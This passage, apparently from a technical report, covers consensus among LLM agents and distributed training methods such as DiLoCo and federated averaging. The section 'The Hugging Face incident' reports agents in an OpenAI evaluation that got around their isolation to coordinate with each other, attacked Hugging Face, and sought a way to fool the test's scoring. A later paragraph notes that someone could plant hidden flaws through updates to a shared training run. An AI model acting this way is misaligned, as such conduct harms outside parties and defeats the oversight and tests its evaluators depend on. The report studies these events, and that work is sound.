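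A second round helps only if agents give up wrong answers and keep right ones. In their proofs, Ruan and colleagues make the stronger assumption that an agent who reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this with a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. After reading DeepSeek-R1's work, Llama went from 3% to 54% on competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 changed only 10 of its 90 answers after reading Llama's work, and went from 70% to 72%. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one pair of models, which differ widely in ability, on problems where a reader can check the reasoning. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them and sometimes failed to question wrong information.

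News stories are harder to check than sums. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge whether claims were true or false, using 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already examined. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all fairly old. In each round, every agent gave a vote y (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence p between 0 and 1. A formula then combined the agent's own vote with its neighbours' votes:

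s = (α × p × y + (1 − α) × sum of neighbours' p × y) / (α × p + (1 − α) × sum of neighbours' p)

The agent's new vote was "false" if s was at least 0.5, and "true" otherwise. The number α sets how much an agent relies on itself. At α = 0.75, its own vote counts three times as much as an equally confident neighbour's.

Suppose an agent votes "false" while all its neighbours vote "true", and everyone has a confidence of 0.8. With two neighbours, s is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.6, and the agent keeps its vote. With six neighbours, s is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or about 0.33, and the agent switches. Better-connected groups should therefore agree sooner, and they did. At α = 0.75, GPT-4o agents with two neighbours each took an average of 5.1 rounds to agree, while fully connected agents took 3.4.

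More links also raised accuracy on average, from 79% to 85%. But Han and colleagues warn that the same links spread mistakes faster. If most agents start out wrong, a well-connected group soon agrees unanimously and confidently on the wrong answer, and its agreement looks like evidence that the answer is right.

Fully connected GPT-4o agents that ignored their own previous votes and copied their neighbours (α = 0) were slower and less accurate than agents that gave their own votes more weight. They took 5.8 rounds and reached 74% accuracy. The fastest arrangement was a single hub that collected six votes and decided in one round. At α = 0.75, it was right 82% of the time, only slightly worse than the fully connected group, but the result depends entirely on the hub. Because a fixed formula combined the votes, these figures are better evidence about network shape than about how language models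 persuade each other.

Network shape also matters when agents never discuss anything. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play a naming game over 432 runs. Each agent was linked to three others. At every step, two linked agents each picked one of ten letters at the same time, and both gained points if the letters matched. Agents could not propose a letter to the whole group, and they saw only the results of their own last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

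A longer memory made agents slower to settle on a letter in well-mixed networks, where short paths connect everyone. In networks of tight clusters, it made them settle sooner, but different clusters settled on different letters. Someone who measured only how quickly behaviour stopped changing would have counted this as rapid agreement.

The agents chose as if they expected each partner to do what their recent partners had done, and tried to match it. Choosing this way makes the letter used within a cluster hard to dislodge. The agents that linked different parts of the network did worst, presumably because their neighbours were using different letters.

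### How much the agents have to say

In all these tasks, agents had to end up with matching answers or choices. Teams often have a harder job, in which each member has part of the information and the answer depends on all of it. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how many bits the parties must exchange to compute such an answer. It helps explain why only some jobs suit a team.

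Some jobs need almost no communication. Suppose a thousand agents each have a different page of a novel, and someone asks where the captain was born. The agent with the right page answers and the rest stay silent, so a longer novel would need more agents but no more messages.

Other jobs need some communication but become much faster when agents share the work. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a record lists a million swaps between cups. One agent would have to follow all the swaps in order, but a thousand agents can each take a stretch of a thousand. Most of them don't know where the ball is when their stretch begins, so each works out where a ball under each of the five cups would end up, which takes only five numbers to report. The agents then combine neighbouring reports in pairs, and after ten rounds they have the answer. The whole job takes about as long as following a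 thousand swaps, plus ten rounds of communication. This is faster than using one agent unless each round takes longer than following about 100,000 swaps.

A third kind of job needs so much exchange that extra agents hardly help. Suppose each agent knows who one employee's boss is, and together they must find who is ten levels above Ana. The agent that knows Ana's boss is Ben must pass this to the agent that knows Ben's boss, and so on, so ten levels take about ten rounds. Sending everything to one agent takes a single round, but that agent must then read the whole list. When agents sort a list together, almost any item may belong in another agent's part of it, so the number of bits they must send grows with the amount of data.

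Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested language models on 30 tasks that they grouped by how much exchange each task needs. They split the data equally among 2 to 100 agents and let the agents decide what to send and to whom. Every agent had to submit an answer. The strongest of the three open models they tried, DeepSeek-V3.1, had these success rates:

| Type of task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
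|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect one result from each agent (such as finding the largest number) | 85% | 69% | 38% | 41% |
| Pass results along a chain (such as running totals) | 62% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| Exchange data among all agents (such as sorting) | 36% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A single agent could often do the tasks alone. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data for each task to one copy of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, and it did better than teams of copies of the same model at every team size and on every type of task. On tasks like sorting, one agent succeeded 80% of the time, while two agents working together succeeded 41% of the time. Dividing the work made results worse in these tests, but it could still help when there is more data than one agent can read.

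The agents were fairly good at choosing whom to talk to. When looking for the largest number, they sent their results to one agent without being told to, which is the most efficient arrangement for that task. On tasks like sorting, this worked badly because the central agent received more than it could handle. The agents also didn't send enough additional messages as teams grew. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent about three messages each in pairs and about 14 each in teams of 100, although each agent in those teams had 99 others to hear from.

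Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs to find out what went wrong. In 37% of them, agents submitted an answer too early. One agent answered 208 after hearing from 28 of the 100 agents, when the right answer was 114. In 30% of runs, the agents ended with different answers, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems. In one run, where 100 agents had to compute a single checksum, 86 gave the same answer and the other 14 gave eleven different ones.

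### The Hugging Face incident

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and the worst results for settling on a number come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Larger models did better in almost every comparison, so the best models of 2026 would probably fail less often, though how much less is unknown, especially in large groups.

Some evidence on newer models comes from an accident during a July 2026 test, in which OpenAI measured the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Some ran its GPT-5.6 Sol model and some ran an unreleased one. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for each other, and many of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the group's growth in *Brief independent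 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or roughly 60 each.

The group could change direction quickly. After one agent found the original method, another posted a result early on 11 July that made the attack look promising. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to pursue it, and by that afternoon most of the agents then using the board were taking part. About 700 joined in all, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. A firm would be doing well to move several hundred employees to new work in a day.

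The agents developed some organisation. One of them handed out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed parts of the work on to others. Agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's use of shared tools. These didn't always work, and some efforts broke down into conflicts. The main organiser remarked on how much work was being duplicated.

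METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to try things out for the others. But by 13 July the group had not achieved its main aim, a general way to fool the test's scoring system. METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Activity fell on 12 July, after many agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified.

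This case shows that hundreds of recent agents can turn to a new joint project within hours, using only written messages. Because it is a single uncontrolled case, we can't tell from it how often this would happen or whether a differently organised group would have been faster. The 1,200 agents were also a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, since they were the ones that found the board and chose to use it. METR had to rely on AI systems to sort through most of the material, and it warns that these systems were often unreliable.

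The agents also had an easier problem than the groups in the experiments. Many of them already wanted the same thing, a way to pass a test they believed they could not pass honestly, so they had little to bargain over. They did not all have to agree, either. Work on the message board went ahead without the agents that preferred to do something else, whereas in the checksum task, 14 dissenting agents out of 100 were enough to make the run fail.

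## Sharing what was learned by averaging parameters

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to write down whatever they wanted the others to know. Copies of a network that are still in training can instead share what they learn by averaging their parameters. Engineers routinely train large models this way because a single chip would take far too long. They train many copies on different data and then combine the copies' parameters, a step they call synchronisation.

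Averaging parameters is in one respect easier than reaching consensus on a decision, because the copies don't have to pick one proposal out of several. An average that leaves out a few copies is usually still a good update. The hard part is the size of the messages, since each can be as large as the model.

### Averaging at every step

Training works in small steps. At each step, a copy reads a batch of text and computes a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter. Each number measures how the model's error on that batch would change if that parameter rose slightly. The copy then adjusts its parameters by applying a rule called an optimiser to the gradient.

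In data-parallel training, every copy of the model computes a gradient on its own batch, and the copies average their gradients before changing any parameters. If four copies compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter, they all use the average, 0.2. Since the copies started out identical and all make the same change, they stay identical. The result is the same as if one machine had processed all four batches at once.

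This takes a great deal of bandwidth, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 192 billion bits, which takes 64 seconds to send once at 3 billion bits (3 gigabits, or Gbit) per second. A step of computation might take one to five seconds. So b/B, the time to push the message onto the link, is by far the largest part of an exchange, whereas computing time was the largest part in conversations between language models. Latency matters very little, because a signal crosses 4,000 km of fibre in 20 ms.

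If every copy sent its whole gradient to every other copy, the amount each one sent would grow with the number of copies. Engineers avoid this with a procedure called all-reduce. In a common version, the copies form a ring. With four copies, each divides its gradient into quarters. In the first turn, each copy sends one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After three turns, every copy has the finished total for one quarter. The copies then pass the finished quarters round the ring for three more turns, until every copy has all four. By the end, each copy has sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the whole gradient.

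With M copies, the factor is 2(M − 1)/M, which is always less than 2. For eight copies it is 1.75, which turns the 64 seconds into 112. The disadvantage, as Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, is that the whole exchange runs only as fast as its slowest link, and a single broken link can abort it.

Data-parallel training therefore suits a single data centre with very fast links. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) considered training a 5-billion-parameter model this way across eight sites, with one-second steps. They estimated that the sites would need links of 198 Gbit per second for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post about the same work, describes 2 to 5 Gbit per second as achievable over existing connections between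 data centres.

### Federated averaging

If the links are slow, copies can average less often. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging in 2016 for uses such as keyboard prediction, where the text people type stays on their phones. In each round, a sample of phones train their copies for many steps, and the server averages the parameters they send back, giving more weight to phones with more data. If a phone with 300 examples ends with a parameter at 1.2 and a phone with 100 examples ends with it at 2.0, the new value is 1.4.

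In experiments by McMahan's group, averaging parameters took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging gradients at every step. It needs fewer rounds because each phone does more computation between them. Phones can handle the extra computation because each has little data to work through.

Rounds can be slow, partly because home and mobile connections usually send data more slowly than they receive it. A small model with 10 million parameters at 32 bits each takes up 320 million bits, or 320 megabits (Mbit). A phone that downloads at 100 Mbit per second and uploads at 10 would receive the model in about 3 seconds but need 32 seconds to send it back.

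Phones also drop out when they run out of battery or lose their signal, and many take part only while charging on a home network. A server that waited for every phone could wait for hours. Operators therefore select more phones than they need and go ahead once enough have responded. This keeps rounds short, but people whose phones are rarely available have less influence on the model.

### DiLoCo

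In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted this idea to large language models. They called their method DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Each copy now runs on a whole cluster of chips with fast links between them, and only the links between clusters are slow. There are usually far fewer copies than in federated learning, and all of them take part in every round. A round goes as follows:

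1. Every copy starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each copy m trains alone for H local steps on its own share of the data and ends with parameters θ_m.
3. Each copy computes its outer gradient, which is the change over those steps: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The copies average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, uses this average to update the shared parameters: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

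Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0 and three copies end at 1.7, 1.9 and 1.5. Their outer gradients are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. If the outer optimiser simply subtracts this average, the new value is 1.7, the average of the three copies.

DiLoCo uses momentum instead, which means that the outer optimiser also takes earlier rounds into account. In its basic form, the optimiser keeps a running total v for each parameter:

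v_new = β × v + Δ

θ_new = θ − γ × v_new

β sets how much of the old total remains, and γ sets the size of the update. With β at 0.9, γ at 0.7 and a total of 0.4 from earlier rounds, the new total is 0.36 + 0.3, or 0.66. The parameter then falls by about 0.46, to 1.54. It moves further than it would with plain averaging because earlier rounds moved the parameter in the same direction. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which has slightly different arithmetic. In DiLoCo's experiments, it produced much better models than plain averaging did.

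Momentum also makes training harder to set up. In *DistP*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 823 million parameters with several outer optimisers. With plain averaging, the best learning rate (the size of each local step) for one value of H also worked for others. With momentum, changing H could require retuning both the local and outer learning rates, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

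The choice of H is a trade-off between communication and quality. Koneputugodage and colleagues trained eight copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They simulated what fraction of the time the chips would spend computing if the copies communicated over home internet connections. The last column below is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

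| Local steps between synchronisations | Time spent computing at 100 Mbit/s | Time spent computing at 200 Mbit/s | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (data-parallel) | 1% | 1% | 17.5 |
| 100 | 36% | 53% | 18.7 |
| 500 | 74% | 85% | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 92% | 28.2 |

At 1,000 local steps, the chips were rarely idle but the model was much worse. The run had only about 19,000 steps, so the copies synchronised just 19 times and drifted apart in between. The gap with data-parallel training was smaller in longer runs. After 30 billion tokens, copies that synchronised every 100 steps had a perplexity of 15.5, compared with 14.9 for data-parallel training.

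### Fragments, overlap and compression

DiLoCo sends fewer messages, but each one still covers the whole model, and the copies sit idle until the exchange ends. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduces three changes to address these problems.

First, the copies synchronise the model one fragment at a time. With two equal fragments and H = 100, they might exchange the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each parameter is still synchronised every 100 steps, but each exchange involves only half the model. If a 12-billion-parameter model is split into 24 equal fragments, each fragment is 8 billion bits. Sending one takes about 2.7 seconds at 3 Gbit per second, or 4.7 seconds with the all-reduce factor for eight copies.

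Second, the copies keep training while a fragment travels. The average is slightly out of date when it arrives, because each copy has since changed its own version of the fragment. Each copy then blends the average with its own version. Long delays do some harm, but in tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five steps, because longer delays saved little extra time in their simulation.

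Third, they compress the outer gradients to 4 bits per parameter. One bit gives the direction of the change and the other three its rough size. This cuts the 8-billion-bit fragment to 2 billion bits, which takes two-thirds of a second to send. The copies still do their own calculations at 32 bits.

To test all three changes together, they trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, with 100 local steps between synchronisations. The results were about as good as with data-parallel training:

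| | Data-parallel | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 4,418 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Training time with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
| Training time at 1 Gbit/s | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |
| Final error (loss) | 2.45 | 2.45 |

In simulations of larger models, with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips computing 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gbit per second. Data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit per second respectively. Streaming DiLoCo needs roughly the same bandwidth for a model a hundred times larger because computation per step grows faster than the number of bits to send, so a fragment has more time to arrive. The simulations covered only the bandwidth between data centres, so they are a better guide to how the methods compare than to how long a real run would take.

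### How few bits are enough

Compressing further than 4 bits is risky. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model. Compared with 16 bits, the model's error rose by 0.09% at 4 bits, 32% at 2 bits and 83% at 1 bit.

Two bits can work if the copies make up later for what they leave out. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had each copy send only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each copy also kept a running record, e, of what it had not sent, and added most of this to its next update:

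sent = compress(β × e + Δ)

e_new = β × e + Δ − sent

Suppose a parameter changes by 0.1 in every round, too little to be among the 64 largest changes. With β at 0.95, the unsent amount grows to 0.195 in the second round and about 0.285 in the third, and eventually it is large enough to send. Small, steady changes are therefore sent late, whereas a method that kept no record of unsent changes would lose them.

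Each value a copy sends takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position among the 4,096. That makes 896 bits for every 4,096 parameters, about 146 times fewer than sending them all at 32 bits each.

### Very slow links

Home connections of 100 to 200 Mbit per second are 5 to 50 times slower than the links in Douillard and colleagues' simulation of Streaming DiLoCo. In the simulation by Koneputugodage and colleagues, one uncompressed exchange between eight copies took as long as about 180 training steps at 100 Mbit per second. With 100 steps between exchanges, the chips compute for 100 out of every 280 steps' worth of time, or 36% of the time, which matches their results.

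A short overlap hardly helps here. If the model has eight fragments and each exchange overlaps with one step of training, as in Streaming DiLoCo's main tests, the copies save eight steps of waiting out of 180, and the share of time they spend computing rises from 36% to about 37%. Overlaps of five steps would raise it to about 42%. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) also describes Streaming DiLoCo's overlap as limited in practice to a few steps.

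Compression would help much more, but Koneputugodage and colleagues left it out to study the effect of timing alone. Sending an eighth of the bits would cut the exchange from 180 steps to about 23, or three per fragment. An overlap of five steps could then hide the whole exchange.

They tried a much longer overlap instead. Each copy applies its own outer gradient and starts the next round immediately, while the average from the last round is still being transmitted. At 200 Mbit per second, the chips computed 100% of the time instead of 53%. Perplexity after 10 billion tokens was somewhat worse, at 19.4 compared with 18.7. They estimated that training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks this way and 29 weeks with ordinary DiLoCo.

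Part of the loss in quality comes from copies starting the round with slightly different parameters. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues avoid this by keeping two versions of the model and training them in turn. The copies exchange outer gradients for one version while training the other, and every copy applies the same updates. This gave a lower error than the other overlapping methods they tested, but their largest model had only half a billion parameters.

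### When chips fail

Streaming DiLoCo still needs every copy to take part in every exchange, so one broken chip can hold up the whole run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the CAP theorem. In their analogy, consistency means every chip works from the same parameters. Availability means training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means it continues when communication is slow or interrupted. Data-parallel training keeps consistency and gives up the other two. The researchers argue that training should instead give up consistency to keep availability and partition tolerance, because copies can differ for a while without ruining the model.

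Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the rest. A central program called the syncer collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, averages their versions and sends the result to all learners. Learners that have processed more data since the last update get more weight in the average. A learner that was briefly offline catches up as new fragments arrive, while one that was away for longer first fetches a recent copy of the model from a healthy learner.

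The main tests simulated the failures of 1.2 million chips that each broke down about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. Data-parallel training did useful work 58% of the time, even though it could continue without the broken machines. Decoupled DiLoCo split the chips into eight learners of 150,000 each, so a failure interrupted only one-eighth of the system, and it did useful work 88% of the time. Data-parallel training achieved the same percentage when it used only 150,000 chips in total.

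In his blog post, Douillard compares the 88% with 27%, the result for data-parallel training that can't drop broken machines. The 58% is a fairer comparison, because developers already have systems that can drop them.

The failures didn't noticeably harm the models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained 5-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens under the simulated conditions. Average scores on text tests were 69.8% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7% with data-parallel training. The real hardware had thousands of chips rather than a million, so failures that appear only at larger scale could still cause trouble.

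### How long to wait for the others

The syncer has to decide how many learners to wait for. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, with eight learners running on two generations of chip. The slowest ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers artificially varied the speeds by another 10%.

| The syncer waits for | Useful time | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
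|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| One learner | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| One learner, plus a grace period | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

When the syncer waited for only one learner, it usually averaged just that one, so the learners shared little of what they had learned and the model was worse. The grace period solved this without making anyone wait. A fragment has two training steps in which to make its trip, and the syncer can use whatever part of that time is left over:

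spare time = 2 × step time − (time until the first learner reports + time to synchronise)

If each step takes 2 seconds, the first report arrives after 1 second, and synchronisation takes 1.5 seconds, the syncer has 1.5 seconds to spare. It waits for most of that time and includes every learner that reports in the meantime.

A consensus procedure could not safely go ahead with one agent out of eight, because another group of agents might reach a different decision. Here only one result is possible, because the syncer alone determines the shared parameters. The disadvantage is that training depends on the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The team considers these much more stable than the chips that do the training.

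Learners can also join partway through. In one set of experiments, four learners ran throughout and four more were available for part of the run. The extra learners cut Decoupled DiLoCo's training time by 25%. The team estimated that with data-parallel training, the same extra chips would have made the run 2% longer, because bringing them up to date and averaging over longer distances would have taken more time than they saved.

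The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit per second. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one place, because each exchange fitted within the time the learners spent computing. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large data-parallel run across several sites would reserve more bandwidth first.

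### Training over the public internet

Google's learners all belonged to one company, but Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, with help from anyone who wanted to join and had at least eight powerful Nvidia B200 chips. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with about 17 in an average round. They trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. When Lidin and colleagues published their results in March 2026, they described the run as the largest of its kind.

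In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes (30 local steps) and then took an average of 70 seconds to synchronise, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Each copy processed nearly 12 million tokens in those 20 minutes, perhaps 90 novels' worth. After synchronisation, every copy's parameters reflected the text that all 17 had processed.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds Lidin and colleagues give. A compressed update is about 16 billion bits, so downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbit per second would take ten minutes. The figures would fit if each of a participant's eight chips had its own connection of that speed, a combined speed much higher than most homes have.

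Because anyone could join, some participants might be Byzantine and send useless or harmful updates. In each round, a program called a validator checked a sample of the updates to see whether they reduced the model's error. It also checked whether an update helped more on the data that the participant was supposed to use than on other data, which made it harder to copy someone else's work. The system scaled each update relative to the median size to prevent one very large update from dominating the average. About 24 participants sent updates in a typical round, and 17 of the updates went into the average.

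These checks don't give the kind of guarantee the 3f + 1 rule does. An undetected bad update may do little harm, since later training can correct it. But someone who plants a hidden flaw without raising the model's overall error would probably be harder to catch.

The finished model scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam questions. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different data and methods, but it suggests that slow links and changing participants did not ruin the model.

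Participants with weaker hardware can't hold a model of this size. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a run in which each participant held only one stage of the model, so nobody had all the parameters. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, came and went as they trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

Both runs are small compared with the training of leading models. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, took about 80 times as many. About 135 chips contributed to a typical round of Covenant-72B's training, whereas Douillard and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that modern runs may use tens of thousands.

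Slow links are no longer the main obstacle to closing this gap, since synchronisation took only about 5% of Covenant-72B's running time. A larger run would need many more people with expensive chips, and averaging might work less well if each of them trained a separate copy. When Koneputugodage and colleagues went from 8 to 16 copies with the same total text per step, DiLoCo's perplexity rose from 18.7 to 20.0, while that of data-parallel training fell slightly.

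## How far copies drift apart, and how averaging pulls them back

In the DiLoCo experiments, the averaged model was worse when the copies trained alone for longer and when there were more copies. Copies that train separately become less alike, which engineers call drift, and averaging very different networks can produce a poor one.

Engineers measure drift by the consensus distance, which is the average distance of the copies' parameters from their mean. In the earlier DiLoCo example, three copies ended at 1.7, 1.9 and 1.5. They are 0, 0.2 and 0.2 away from their mean of 1.7, so their consensus distance is about 0.13. With billions of parameters, a copy's distance from the mean is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each parameter.

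### Chance and different data

Copies drift apart partly by chance. Even if they train on random shares of the same text, each reads different sentences at each step, so each gets a slightly different gradient. These differences partly cancel over many steps, so the distance between copies grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If each step shifts one copy relative to another by 0.01 in a random direction, the two are about 0.1 apart after 100 steps.

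Copies that learn from different kinds of data drift apart faster, because the data keep moving their parameters in different directions. If the gap between two copies grows by 0.01 per step in a constant direction, they are 1.0 apart after 100 steps. Copies trained on phones have this problem because the phones' owners type different things. Bostrom's billion copies would have it too, if each spent an hour on different work and stored what it learned in its parameters instead of a database.

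In 2018, Yue Zhao and colleagues gave each device examples of only one class, such as pictures of cats, and the accuracy of federated averaging fell by up to 55%. They traced the drop to weight divergence, the gap between the averaged parameters and the ones that training on all the data in one place would have produced. The gap grew as each device's mix of classes became less like the overall mix. Giving every device the same small set of examples, 5% of the data, raised accuracy on a standard image test by about 30%. But people often choose federated learning because they don't want to share data.

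More rounds of averaging don't always solve the problem. Suppose two copies have one parameter, x. The first copy's data give an error of x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the second's give 9(x − 10)²/2, which is lowest at 10. The total error is lowest at x = 9, because the second copy's error rises much more steeply. Copies that average their gradients at every step will reach 9. But if each copy trains alone until it reaches its own best value, they end at 0 and 10, and their average is 5. Every later round also ends at 0 and 10, so the average stays at 5.

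SCAFFOLD, a method that Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues published in 2020, corrects for this "client drift". Each copy i keeps an estimate c_i of its own usual gradient, and all the copies share the average of these estimates, c. In place of its own gradient g_i, the copy then uses

g_i − c_i + c

At x = 9, the two copies' gradients are 9 and −9, which average 0. The first copy's corrected gradient is 9 − 9 + 0 = 0, and the second's is −9 + 9 + 0 = 0, so both stay at 9, where they should be. The estimates are as large as the model, so sending them with it takes about twice as many bits per exchange. The estimates also go out of date on phones that rarely take part.

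### Averaging in pairs

In gossip averaging, each copy averages with only one or a few others in each round, so agreement spreads through the group without all the copies having to average at once.

Suppose four agents hold the numbers 0, 4, 8 and 12, whose mean is 6. Their squared disagreement, the sum of their squared distances from the mean, is 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80. They can pair up in three ways:

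| Pairs | Numbers after averaging | Squared disagreement left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with 4, 8 with 12 | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 64 |
| 0 with 8, 4 with 12 | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 16 |
| 0 with 12, 4 with 8 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

If they choose at random, about 27 of the 80 remains on average, or one third. This share is the contraction factor. For M agents in random pairs, Koneputugodage and colleagues give it as (M − 2) / (2(M − 1)), which is 0.43 for eight agents and nearly one half for large groups.

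Halving the squared disagreement 20 times divides it by just over a million, so about 20 rounds are enough for a millionfold reduction. The number is nearly the same for a hundred agents as for a million. (The distance itself falls only a thousandfold, since it is the square root.)

Gossip is much slower if agents can only reach their neighbours. Suppose agents stand in a ring and each averages its number with its two neighbours' numbers. In the worst case, a millionfold reduction takes about 51 rounds with 10 agents, 5,250 with 100 and 525,000 with 1,000. The number of rounds grows as the square of the number of agents, because information moves back and forth as it spreads.

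With all-reduce, a hundred copies in a ring get the exact average in 198 turns because they pass on partial sums instead of blending them, so the ring itself isn't what makes gossip slow. Unlike all-reduce, gossip can continue when a link breaks, with slightly weaker averaging.

Gossip also takes a lot of bandwidth if the copies need to agree closely. Sending a 10-billion-parameter model at 3 Gbit per second takes 53 seconds, so 20 rounds take almost 18 minutes. All-reduce would give the exact average in under two minutes. Gossip therefore makes sense for training mainly because the copies only need to agree roughly, and one round of averaging between periods of training may be enough.

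### A limit on drift

In the gossip method that Koneputugodage's team developed, copies average twice per round. They average their parameters in the background while they train, then stop to average their outer gradients. The team proved that the average squared distance between two copies is at most

2η²σ²HF, where F = 1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

The limit is 2η²σ²HF, where η is the learning rate, σ² is the most that the gradients can vary by chance, and H is the number of local steps. ρ₁ is the contraction factor for averaging parameters in the background, and ρ₂ is the contraction factor for averaging outer gradients.

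The formula follows from how much disagreement each round adds and removes. Local training adds at most D = 2η²σ²H. Averaging the parameters leaves a share ρ₁ of the old disagreement, and averaging the outer gradients leaves a share ρ₂ of the new. The disagreement at the start of a round, V, levels off when V = ρ₁V + ρ₂D, so V = ρ₂D / (1 − ρ₁). The copies then drift by up to another D during the round, which brings the total to D × F.

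If both contraction factors are one half, F is 2. If the copies average nothing except some of their outer gradients, ρ₁ is 1 and there is no limit, because old disagreement never shrinks. DiLoCo's copies, however, average their outer gradients completely, so they start each round with no disagreement and F is 1.

The proof assumes that the error is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, with no low points above the lowest level. It also assumes that all copies draw on the same data and move in the same direction on average. The limit therefore covers random drift but not the faster drift that occurs when copies use different data.

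Koneputugodage and colleagues compared four ways of averaging eight copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 100 local steps per round. The difference in predictions below is between each copy's next-token probabilities and those of the averaged model.

| What the copies average | F | Peak distance in parameters | Peak difference in predictions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer gradients, all copies (DiLoCo) | 1 | 65.5 | 0.21 | 18.7 |
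| Parameters, all copies; outer gradients, in pairs | 1.5 to 2 | 106.5 | 0.22 | 18.8 |
| Parameters only, all copies | 2 | 145.1 | 0.34 | 19.4 |
| Parameters and outer gradients, both in pairs | Over 2 | 234.8 | 0.24 | 19.4 |

The distances came out in the order that F predicts. They also grew with H roughly as chance would suggest. With DiLoCo, 500 local steps gave a peak distance 2.3 times that of 100 steps, and 1,000 steps gave 3.1 times, close to the square roots of 5 and 10. (This takes the figures as plain distances, as the paper's main text defines them. An appendix squares them.)

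But distance was a poor guide to how well training went. Copies that averaged everything in pairs were 60% further apart than copies that averaged only their parameters, yet their perplexity was slightly lower. In another test, which used Streaming DiLoCo's overlap without its other parts, training collapsed after about 900 steps. The distance between copies peaked at only 22, a third of what ordinary DiLoCo reached, while the difference in their predictions rose to about ten times its usual level.

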